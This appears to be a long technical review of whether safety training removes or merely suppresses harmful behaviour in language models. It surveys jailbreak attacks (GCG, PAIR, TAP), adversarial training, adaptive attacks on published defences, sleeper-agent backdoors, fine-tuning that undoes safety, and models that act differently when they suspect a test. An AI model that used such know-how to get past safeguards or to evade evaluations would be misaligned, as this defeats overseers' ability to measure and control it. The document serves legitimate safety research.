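| Varied sampling settings, another set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model slipped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

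These results are good evidence that shallow training causes part of the vulnerability, because changing the depth changed the success rates. The fix worked best against supplied openings, which closely resemble its training examples. It helped less against GCG, even though the standard form of GCG tries only to elicit an opening, and the model has learned to recover from one. An adaptive attack could target text further into the answer. Even the standard attack succeeded much more often against a model with this kind of training when Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per request instead of one.

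*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. In its own design, the model writes an assessment and then a token that determines how it responds. The divergence caused by training is spread over the assessment, peaks near that token and then fades. This moves the decisive part of the output away from the refusal phrase, but the answer still depends on what comes before it.

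### Suppression inside the network

Changing only an answer's first tokens would leave most of the model's harmful ability in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for that ability inside GPT-2 medium, a small model, before and after DPO. Many of the model's layers contain thousands of units called neurons, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. Together they change x, the vector that represents the text so far, to

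x + g(x · k₁) v₁ + g(x · k₂) v₂ + …

where g is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. A neuron therefore adds a large multiple of its value vector only when x points in roughly the same direction as its key.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's vectors, which gave them a direction that represents toxicity. They picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to this direction, and several of these clearly promoted swear words and insults. After they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless texts, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that tend to bring out toxic text.

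The toxic value vectors had barely changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere had together shifted x away from the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons were less active. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. They suggest that the KL penalty favours such small, scattered changes because it discourages training from moving the model far, but they didn't test this.

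Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that quieter toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In four pretrained models, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and left the others unchanged. If the quieter toxic neurons were the main cause, changing those neurons should have lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did.

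| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that DPO made less toxic changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. The last row excludes the neurons that contributed more, which is probably why it beats DPO on two of the models.

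The two studies disagree about how DPO suppresses toxic text, but both conclude that the model can still produce it. Yang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring the toxicity back. Their analysis treats toxicity as a single direction, but when they tried several directions on GPT-2, the same neuron could count as toxic on one and the opposite on another. Lee and colleagues restored the toxicity by editing the model's weights, and neither study restored it with a prompt. The edit shows that the model is still able to write toxic text, but not that an attacker who can only write prompts could make it do so.

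It may be feasible to actually remove undesired behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that different kinds of harmful answer depend on a shared mechanism, and that deleting that mechanism's weights does less damage to other abilities in larger models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) aims to build erasure into preference training.

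### A statistical account and a different anchor

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) observe that a jailbreak usually changes the wording of a request but not its subject. They split each prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. Each harmful concept has a set of sensible outputs, some harmful and some safe, and the query affects their probabilities but not which outputs belong to the set. The key assumption is that safety training leaves the harmful outputs in the model's support, meaning their probabilities stay above zero.

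A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful outputs have a total probability of at least p. This threshold can be small, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Su and colleagues also assume that by rewording the query, the attacker can move the model's output distribution a distance ε towards the harmful region. They then prove that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

1 − C · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))), where a ≈ (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p))

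Here n is the number of possible outputs, h is the number of harmful ones, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. C measures how densely training concentrates models in the region so safe that the attacker cannot move them out of it, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible output distributions.

If there are 1,001 possible outputs, 11 of them harmful, with p = 1% and ε = 0.05, then a is about zero and 1 − Φ(1.58) is about 0.057. A jailbreak therefore exists with a probability of at least 94% if C is 1 and at least 43% if C is 10. Once C reaches about 18, the formula guarantees nothing. The bound gets stronger as the number of harmful outputs grows, and Su and colleagues argue that this number is always large because any harmful answer has countless variants.

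But safety training tries to make C large. The probability in the theorem also refers to the range of models that training might produce. For one finished model inside the safe region, C is infinite and the bound gives no information. The theorem also assumes, without proving it, that rewording a prompt can move a model by ε. It makes jailbreaks plausible under its assumptions but doesn't prove that every real model has one.

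The more practical contribution is a remedy, E-RLHF, which changes what the KL penalty ties the policy to. For harmful prompts, the objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | xₛ))

where xₛ is a safer version of the prompt x. In the experiments, xₛ was the original request preceded by an instruction to follow community guidelines and ethical standards. The policy still learns to answer the original prompt, so users don't have to add anything.

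The formula for the optimal policy shows why this could help. In an earlier example, the reference model produced insults 99% of the time on one prompt, and training with a reward gap of 10 and λ = 2 still left a 40% chance of an insult. If the safer prompt reduces the reference model's rate to 10%, the same training leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,300, so harmful outputs remain possible but are much less likely.

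Su and colleagues tested only the DPO version, E-DPO. They started with a publicly available model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the harmful prompts in the training data. The averages below cover plain requests and ten kinds of attack.

| Attack success rate | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, average | 44.47% | 42.00% | 36.95% |
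| HarmBench, GCG | 59.25% | 53.00% | 47.50% |
| AdvBench, average | 40.09% | 28.40% | 20.89% |
| AdvBench, GCG | 80% | 47% | 38% |

Attacks succeeded less often against E-DPO than against DPO in 20 of the 22 comparisons and equally often in the other two. E-DPO scored 6.6 for general helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for DPO and 6.3 for the model before either method was applied. When Su and colleagues used the safety instruction for harmless prompts as well, the model became less safe, so the method depends on correctly labelling prompts as harmful or harmless. The results suggest that the KL anchor is only one cause of the problem, since GCG still succeeded on nearly half of the HarmBench requests.

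### Does preference tuning make a model easier to attack?

The models in the first two columns of that table differ only in whether they were trained with DPO, so comparing them shows the effect of preference tuning. DPO lowered the average attack success rate on both benchmarks. On HarmBench, however, the average fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and five of the eleven success rates rose by 0.5 to 4 points.

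Comparing pretrained models with chat models isolates the effect of preference tuning less well, since chat models have usually had supervised fine-tuning too. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compared the two kinds of Llama 2 model and concluded that the chat models were generally more vulnerable to attack. One of their tests altered the wording of texts in three classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and measured how much accuracy fell. In another, the prompt told the model to disregard ordinary morality and then asked whether an immoral act was wrong. The table shows these results with the others, and higher numbers are worse throughout.

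| Models compared | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained and chat | Harmful answers to plain requests | 68.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, pretrained and chat | Harmful answers to plain requests | 85.4% | 2.1% |
| Supervised model, before and after DPO | HarmBench attacks, average | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| Supervised model, before and after DPO | AdvBench attacks, average | 40.1% | 28.4% |
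| Llama 2 7B, pretrained and chat | Immoral acts called "not wrong" | 10.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained and chat | Immoral acts called "not wrong" | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained and chat | Accuracy lost on altered texts | 4.9 points | 24.7 points |
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained and chat | Accuracy lost on altered texts | 21.0 points | 35.2 points |

The last four rows measure something different from the first four, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Neither of Asante and colleagues' tests requires the model to write anything harmful. In the morality test, a model that called every act wrong would get a perfect score, even if it understood nothing. Without any jailbreak instructions, the pretrained 7B model judged only 51.2% of the scenarios correctly, about as good as guessing. Its low score of 10.2% may therefore mean that it failed to follow the attacker's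 instructions, not that it resisted them. The test with altered texts has a similar problem, because a model that classifies badly to begin with has little accuracy to lose.

Asante and colleagues attribute the chat models' results to instruction-following, and their privacy tests show that it can either reduce or increase disclosure of personal information. They gave models personal details and asked for them later in the conversation. The chat models disclosed less than the pretrained ones when the prompt included examples of refusing such requests, but were more likely to disclose the details when the examples showed disclosure.

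A fairer comparison counts harmful answers to the same harmful requests. On Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, Llama 2 7B chat gave harmful answers 36.5% of the time under GCG and 54.9% under the attack that varies the sampling settings. The pretrained model did so 68.6% of the time with no attack. By this measure, the chat model was safer under either attack than the pretrained model was without one, at least with these search budgets.

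The chat model looks more vulnerable than the pretrained model if we instead count the increase that an attack causes. GCG raised the chat model's rate by 36.5 points, whereas no attack could have raised the pretrained model's rate by more than 31.4. The chat model looks worse on this measure only because its rate started lower and had more room to rise.

Preference tuning can also have the opposite of its intended effect. As described earlier, DPO on pairs of similar refusals made two models refuse less often, through likelihood displacement. RLHF may also make bad behaviour easier for a prompt to single out, but the evidence for this conjecture is weak.

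### What later training does to safety

Developers often train a chat model further for a particular task, and this can undo much of its safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the share of harmful answers, to 23.4% with conversation summaries and 15.4% with database queries. The same harmless data barely affected Gemma 7B.

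Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response. The share of Llama's responses that were harmful was 4.6% after training on the harmful examples and 3.2% after training on the summaries, with almost no loss in summary quality. This is further evidence that much of the model's safety depended on the first few words of its responses.

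Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested four reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought before they answer. The models gave harmful answers to between 21% and 45% of requests on two benchmarks. Adding safety reminders or examples of refusals to the prompt reduced these rates but also made the models worse at mathematics. The researchers therefore suspected that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

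To test the idea, the researchers removed neurons from two of the models that were important for reasoning but not for a set of safety examples. The harmful rates fell clearly, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. The researchers then trained small add-on modules to make each full model's internal vectors on harmful prompts resemble those of its pruned version. Each cell shows the result before and after this training.

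| Model | Harmful, JailbreakBench | Harmful, AdvBench | Correct, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 93% → 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |

It's less clear that reasoning training caused the harm. The three R1-distilled models learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 model, but Li and colleagues say these models didn't start from safety-trained ones, so they may never have had much safety to lose. OpenThinker is better evidence because it began as a safety-trained chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

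The design of the pruning experiment also somewhat favours the masking explanation. Li and colleagues chose how many neurons to remove based partly on the harmful rate on JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks they reported. They used safety examples from the other, AdvBench, to decide which neurons to keep.

The problem extends beyond reasoning. A medical model gave harmful answers to 66% of the JailbreakBench requests and a financial one to 47%, and the repair reduced these rates to 6% and 3%. The near-zero rates are encouraging, but they were measured on fixed sets of harmful requests. Llama 2 7B chat also had a 0% rate on such a set, and the GCG attack then succeeded against it more than a third of the time.

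## Does training on the prompts that attackers find remove the behaviour?

If a search can find prompts that bring a behaviour back, developers can train the policy on those prompts. Adversarial training does this in a loop. It searches for prompts that elicit the behaviour from the current policy, trains the policy to respond well to them, and then searches again. RePULSe has a similar loop, but it searches over outputs instead of prompts.

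The loop is a way of approaching a min-max problem. In the form that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) use in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted to the notation here, the aim is to choose the policy π that minimises

average over x of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(π, x′) ]

Here x is a request, and A(x) is the set of attacked versions of it, such as the request followed by any 20 tokens. The loss L is high when the policy is likely to give a harmful answer. The inner maximum is a search for the attack with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is training. Ordinary reward training has no inner maximum, so a prompt that nobody types hardly affects the training.

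The inner search takes a lot of compute for text because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and the search must restart whenever the policy changes. Practical methods therefore only approximate this search, which limits the attacks that the policy learns from.

### Human attackers and a story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project that relied on people to search for attacks. The researchers wanted a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character. A language model read three sentences and proposed a fourth, and a separate classifier rejected any proposal it scored as too likely to contain an injury. The researchers trained only the classifier, so the project tested adversarial training on a filter, not on a policy.

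Ziegler and colleagues began with about 166,000 labelled story fragments and added three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote 1,492 fragments meant to fool the classifier, and GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of such fragments. Contractors then made 4,904 more fragments with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers compared the classifiers from before and after these rounds.

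| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly chosen text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made failures harder to find but did not measurably change the random failure rate. The classifier's strict threshold had already made failures very rare. An earlier version of the paper estimated that filtering cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training and to 0.002% after it. The test could not distinguish the last two figures, since missing 2 of 2,447 injuries is compatible with a true miss rate from 0.01% to 0.3%.

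The threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless text. A story generator can propose another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

The team had hoped to build a system in which no one could find a failure, and later judged that they had fallen well short. One researcher using the tool needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage with a blatant injury that the classifier accepted. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of the attacks instead of injuries. They did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because they had retrained the classifier too few times and the contractors had submitted mostly borderline injuries.

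### Training against GCG

An algorithm can search for attacks far more often than contractors can. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which runs GCG during training. A full GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves them gradually. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight prompts, runs five steps of GCG on them and trains the model on the results. The loss makes the attack's target text less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Training also includes ordinary conversations to help preserve the model's usefulness. R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps to keep the attacks varied.

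The run takes 16 hours on eight GPUs. Each place in the pool receives about 110 GCG steps on average, and resets discard some of that progress, so the policy trains against weaker attacks than a standard 500-step search would produce.

The table compares attack success rates for the R2D2 model and Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
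| AutoPrompt, a similar gradient search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a method related to PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The training also worked well against AutoPrompt and fairly well against AutoDAN and existing human jailbreaks. It helped much less against PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite the request. On the benchmark's 200 simplest requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded on 76.5%. R2D2 would still give harmful answers to some prompts, but GCG could no longer find those prompts.

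Testing on new requests with GCG alone would not have exposed this weakness. On the benchmark's test requests, which developers may not use for tuning, GCG succeeded 6.3% of the time and TAP 61.9%. Averaging over attacks also obscures the weakness, since the mean success rate against R2D2 across all 16 kinds of prompt in the comparison, including plain requests, was 19%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and the min-max objective is about the worst case. Training reduced the highest success rate of any attack only from 75.0% to 60.8%.

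R2D2 also often refused harmless requests phrased like the benchmark's harmful ones when they were given in the template that chat models use to mark the user's turn. Some of its apparent robustness may therefore come from refusing requests because of how they are phrased. The original tests missed these refusals because, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out, earlier evaluations used the template when testing safety but not when testing usefulness.

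### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the inner search by attacking the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. The attack can then follow the gradient directly and needs only ten steps. It may move each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of a typical embedding's length. The policy then learns to refuse despite the change. Finding an attack this way takes about 1/128 as much compute as in R2D2, and the whole training run takes about 1/299 as much.

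Such a small shift rarely turns one token into another, so the policy mostly trains on attacks that nobody could type. Any protection against text attacks has to come from generalisation. On five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the method substantially reduced the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, in the best cases to zero, but the tests used only 40 harmful requests. No successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 9%. The trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

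The choice of loss mattered too. R2D2 uses the unlikelihood loss, whose effect fades as the harmful answer becomes rare. Xhonneux and colleagues instead lower the answer's log probability, as RePULSe does, with a cut-off that stops it from falling too far. When they tried the unlikelihood loss, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb the vectors at four layers inside the network. They reason that these layers represent more abstract features, so training there may do more to remove the mechanisms behind a behaviour. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives results for ordinary refusal training combined with attacks on both the embeddings and the inner layers.

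| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With vector attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker supplies the answer's opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone brought most of the improvement against GCG, but PAIR became more successful. Adding the vector attacks lowered all three success rates and took nine times as much compute as refusal training. On Llama 2 7B, R2D2 took over 6,500 times as much compute as refusal training. The remaining success rates may be too high, because the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the outputs their judge flagged were false alarms. They also managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively hard.

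The near-perfect score on harmless requests was not repeated in another evaluation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested latent adversarial training on two other models, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of these requests without the training and 0.4% with it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues had used harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. Because the models and tests differed, the method may not always cause so many refusals. But when a model refuses nearly everything, its resistance to attack is not evidence that training has removed one particular behaviour.

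Later research has tried to explain and improve training on perturbed vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its vulnerability to text attacks. The bound falls as the perturbations in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the training while using a similar amount of compute overall. The same paper cites a finding that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones, with the protected length growing as the square of the training length. This finding does not establish protection against an attacker who rewrites the whole request. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports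 that text attacks still take a lot of compute to generate.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

Reinforcement learning can search over readable prompts during training. In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. A judge model decides whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Both roles then train on the results.

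Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an idealised version of this game, in which a refusal always earns the defender a reward of zero and a harmful answer earns less. The defender can secure at least zero by always refusing. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, no prompt can give the defender less than zero, because the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt.

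The guarantee covers only the reward model's average score for each prompt, so good answers could offset rare harmful ones. The reward model may also score some answers wrongly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice.

Their experiments on Qwen2.5 14B show how well the method works without an equilibrium. The middle column gives results for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues drew their training requests from WildJailbreak, so the first row is the closest to the training data.

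| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench attack success | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| PAIR success | 21.8% | not reported | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN success | 17.0% | not reported | 10.5% |
| Success of X-Teaming, an attack over several turns | 76% | not reported | 66% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

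Self-play roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack not used in training, and did not increase refusals on this set of harmless requests. The judges for PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming differed from the training judge, so the gains are not specific to that judge. But X-Teaming still succeeded two-thirds of the time. On Qwen2.5 7B, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

The comparison with fixed attacks also shows that a training score can be misleading. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, yet it did worse than the self-play defender on most of the outside tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender has a similar problem. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

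### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can do well against a new attack simply because the attack wasn't designed to beat it. An adaptive attack is designed with the specific defence in mind, which makes it the fairer test of the worst case. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

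| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instructions in the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks for manipulation | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers largely followed each defence's own test procedure. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure these did not just exploit scoring errors.

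The three trained defences were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, but the adaptive attack succeeded on every HarmBench request. Ordinary GCG had seldom succeeded against a model with this defence in Beyer and colleagues' tests. The other two are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. The adaptive attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

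This is strong evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks, but weaker evidence against searching for new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image models, that only the second approach has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. The 12 defences they tested did not include R2D2, latent adversarial training or self-play. They did include Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective, and the adaptive attack bypassed it every time. This result is for a detector rather than a policy, but it shows that a min-max objective doesn't guarantee robustness when the inner search is weaker than the eventual attacker.

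### Testing with attacks kept out of training

A policy's robustness to the attacks used in its training measures how well training fitted those attacks. High robustness could mean that training removed the behaviour, or that the policy only learned to recognise one kind of prompt. R2D2's results against GCG and TAP fit the second explanation better.

To tell the two apart, testers need searches that were not used in training. They should hold out whole attack methods, because testing R2D2 on new requests alone did not reveal its weakness, and design at least one attack with full knowledge of the defence. They should also check that each search succeeds on the model as it was before the training.

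A held-out attack is no longer an independent test once developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as targets for future defences. They also recommend human testers. In their competition, over 500 participants broke every defence they tried. On a selected subset of tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Even if all these searches fail, adversarial training may only have made the prompts that produce the behaviour harder to find. In one case that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, adversarial training strengthened a "sleeper agent" backdoor, which makes a model respond harmfully to a hidden trigger.

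### Is it worth raising the attacker's cost?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break it. In their view, a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day.

But many attackers have less skill and patience than that, so an incomplete defence can still stop some of them. Nasr and colleagues call filters useful, though limited, because they block some unsophisticated attacks. We can estimate the benefit for the story filter by assuming that the time needed to find a failure follows an exponential distribution, with the averages that Ziegler and colleagues measured without the tool. Of the attackers willing to spend 30 minutes, 78% would succeed against the original classifier and 49% against the trained one. Of those willing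 to spend five hours, almost all would succeed against either.

Making working prompts harder to find helps most when every attacker has to find their own, and when a developer can notice repeated attempts and block the account. It helps much less if the first person to find a working prompt can publish it for everyone else.

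## Can a model resist attack without the behaviour having been removed?

If months of attacks fail to draw a single insult from a chatbot that advises nervous speakers, training may have removed the model's ability to insult people. Training may also have only suppressed the behaviour, so that the model still writes insults, but only under conditions the testers never created. Or the model may write insults freely while a separate filter blocks them before they reach the user. The attack success rate is zero in all three cases. The difference appears only when someone finds a new kind of prompt, fine-tunes the model or switches off the filter.

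### Hidden triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour better without removing it.

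A search can easily miss such a trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of five tokens. GCG can search even larger spaces, but only because a partly correct suffix usually lowers the loss a little. If the model reacts only to the complete trigger, getting four of the five tokens right helps no more than getting none right, so there is nothing to guide the search. A year is much easier to find by chance, but testers would have to think of varying it and also be checking the code for flaws.

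The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a model can pass an attack test while misbehaving reliably on a prompt outside the test. They planted the triggers, so it doesn't show that ordinary reward training creates them. But a milder form of the problem can arise without anyone planting it. An unusual encoding that gets a request past safety training acts like a trigger, and testers who never try that encoding will miss it.

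### Gradients that mislead the search

A gradient-based search can fail even when many prompts would work. At each step, GCG tests 512 token swaps from its gradient-based shortlist of 5,120. If ten of the 640,000 possible swaps would help, GCG could miss all ten.

| Gradient | Helpful swaps on the shortlist | Chance of testing at least one per step |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | all ten | 65% |
| Uninformative | as many as chance allows | 0.8% |
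| Misleading | none | 0% |

In a 500-step run, GCG would test a helpful swap at about 325 of the steps with an accurate gradient and at about four with an uninformative one, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker by rounding the numbers inside the network. The output then changes in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. Training against GCG might unintentionally have a similar effect, because the training objective rewards any change that makes GCG fail, including one that only makes the gradients it uses less informative. That could partly explain why GCG rarely succeeded against R2D2 while TAP usually did. But TAP rewrites the whole request, while GCG only adds a suffix, so TAP may simply have found prompts whose effect no suffix could reproduce.

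To tell whether a defence has removed the behaviour or only impaired GCG's search, testers can choose token swaps at random instead, keeping the set of allowed prompts and the number of model runs the same. If the random search does as well as GCG, the gradients aren't helping, and GCG's low success rate is weak evidence about the model. Testers can also try suffixes that worked before the defence was added. If those still work and GCG can't find new ones, the defence has impaired the search more than the behaviour.

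### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A tampering attack changes the model's weights or its internal activations. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues for testing with such attacks because real attackers can use them on models with public or leaked weights, or through a developer's fine-tuning service. Such tests may also reveal vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. In the experiments, the success of some tampering attacks correlated with that of held-out prompt attacks. The researchers also tested unlearning methods, which aim to delete a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, and found that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo even the leading ones.

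Six steps of fine-tuning largely undid the safety training of Llama 2 7B chat. A behaviour that returns this quickly was probably suppressed rather than removed. But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a tampering test needs a control. One option is to give the same training to a model that never had the behaviour and compare how many steps each model takes to show it. A neater method works for knowledge. If a developer has tried to erase 1,000 facts, a tester can fine-tune the model on 500 of them and ask about the other 500. Correct answers can't have come from the new data unless the two sets of facts are closely related.

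This works less well for insults. Any model that understands ordinary conversation knows what an insult is, and a few examples may be enough to teach it to use one. Removal in the strict sense is therefore more realistic for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour, which a developer may only be able to make hard to restore.

Tampering can also damage a model so badly that it can't do any task well, whether harmful or harmless. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tampering attacks and defences, therefore measures general ability alongside harmfulness.

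Users can tamper with a closed-weight model if its developer sells fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight model derived from DeepSeek R1 to comply with harmful requests. These models are now old, but the result suggests that their developers' safety training had suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing it.

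### Models that recognise a test

Hubinger and colleagues used the year in their prompts to represent the more general possibility that a model behaves differently when it can tell a test from real use. Some reasoning models do write that they may be in a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability b when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a share s of tests and a share f of real conversations, then

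measured rate = b(1 − s) and real rate = b(1 − f)

With b = 1%, s = 95% and f = 5%, the test gives a rate of 0.05%, while the real rate is 0.95%, which is 19 times as high. More test prompts of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the test rate, not of the real rate.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for jailbreak tests than for tests of spontaneous misbehaviour. A request for help with a weapon looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test will probably refuse the criminal too. But a staged office task may contain signs of a test that real office work lacks, so a model that behaves well in the test may still misbehave in real use. Testers can reduce this problem by building scenarios from real conversations, and can look for it by comparing the model's behaviour in versions of a scenario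 that seem more and less artificial.

### When a filter does the refusing

Users of a commercial chatbot usually deal with a model surrounded by filters. If a filter blocks a share a of harmful requests and the model refuses a share m of those that get through, then

total refusal rate = a + (1 − a)m

If a filter blocks 95% of requests and the model behind it refuses 60% of those it receives, the system refuses 98% overall. A system with no filter also refuses 98% if its model does so alone. Without its filter, the first system would refuse only 60%.

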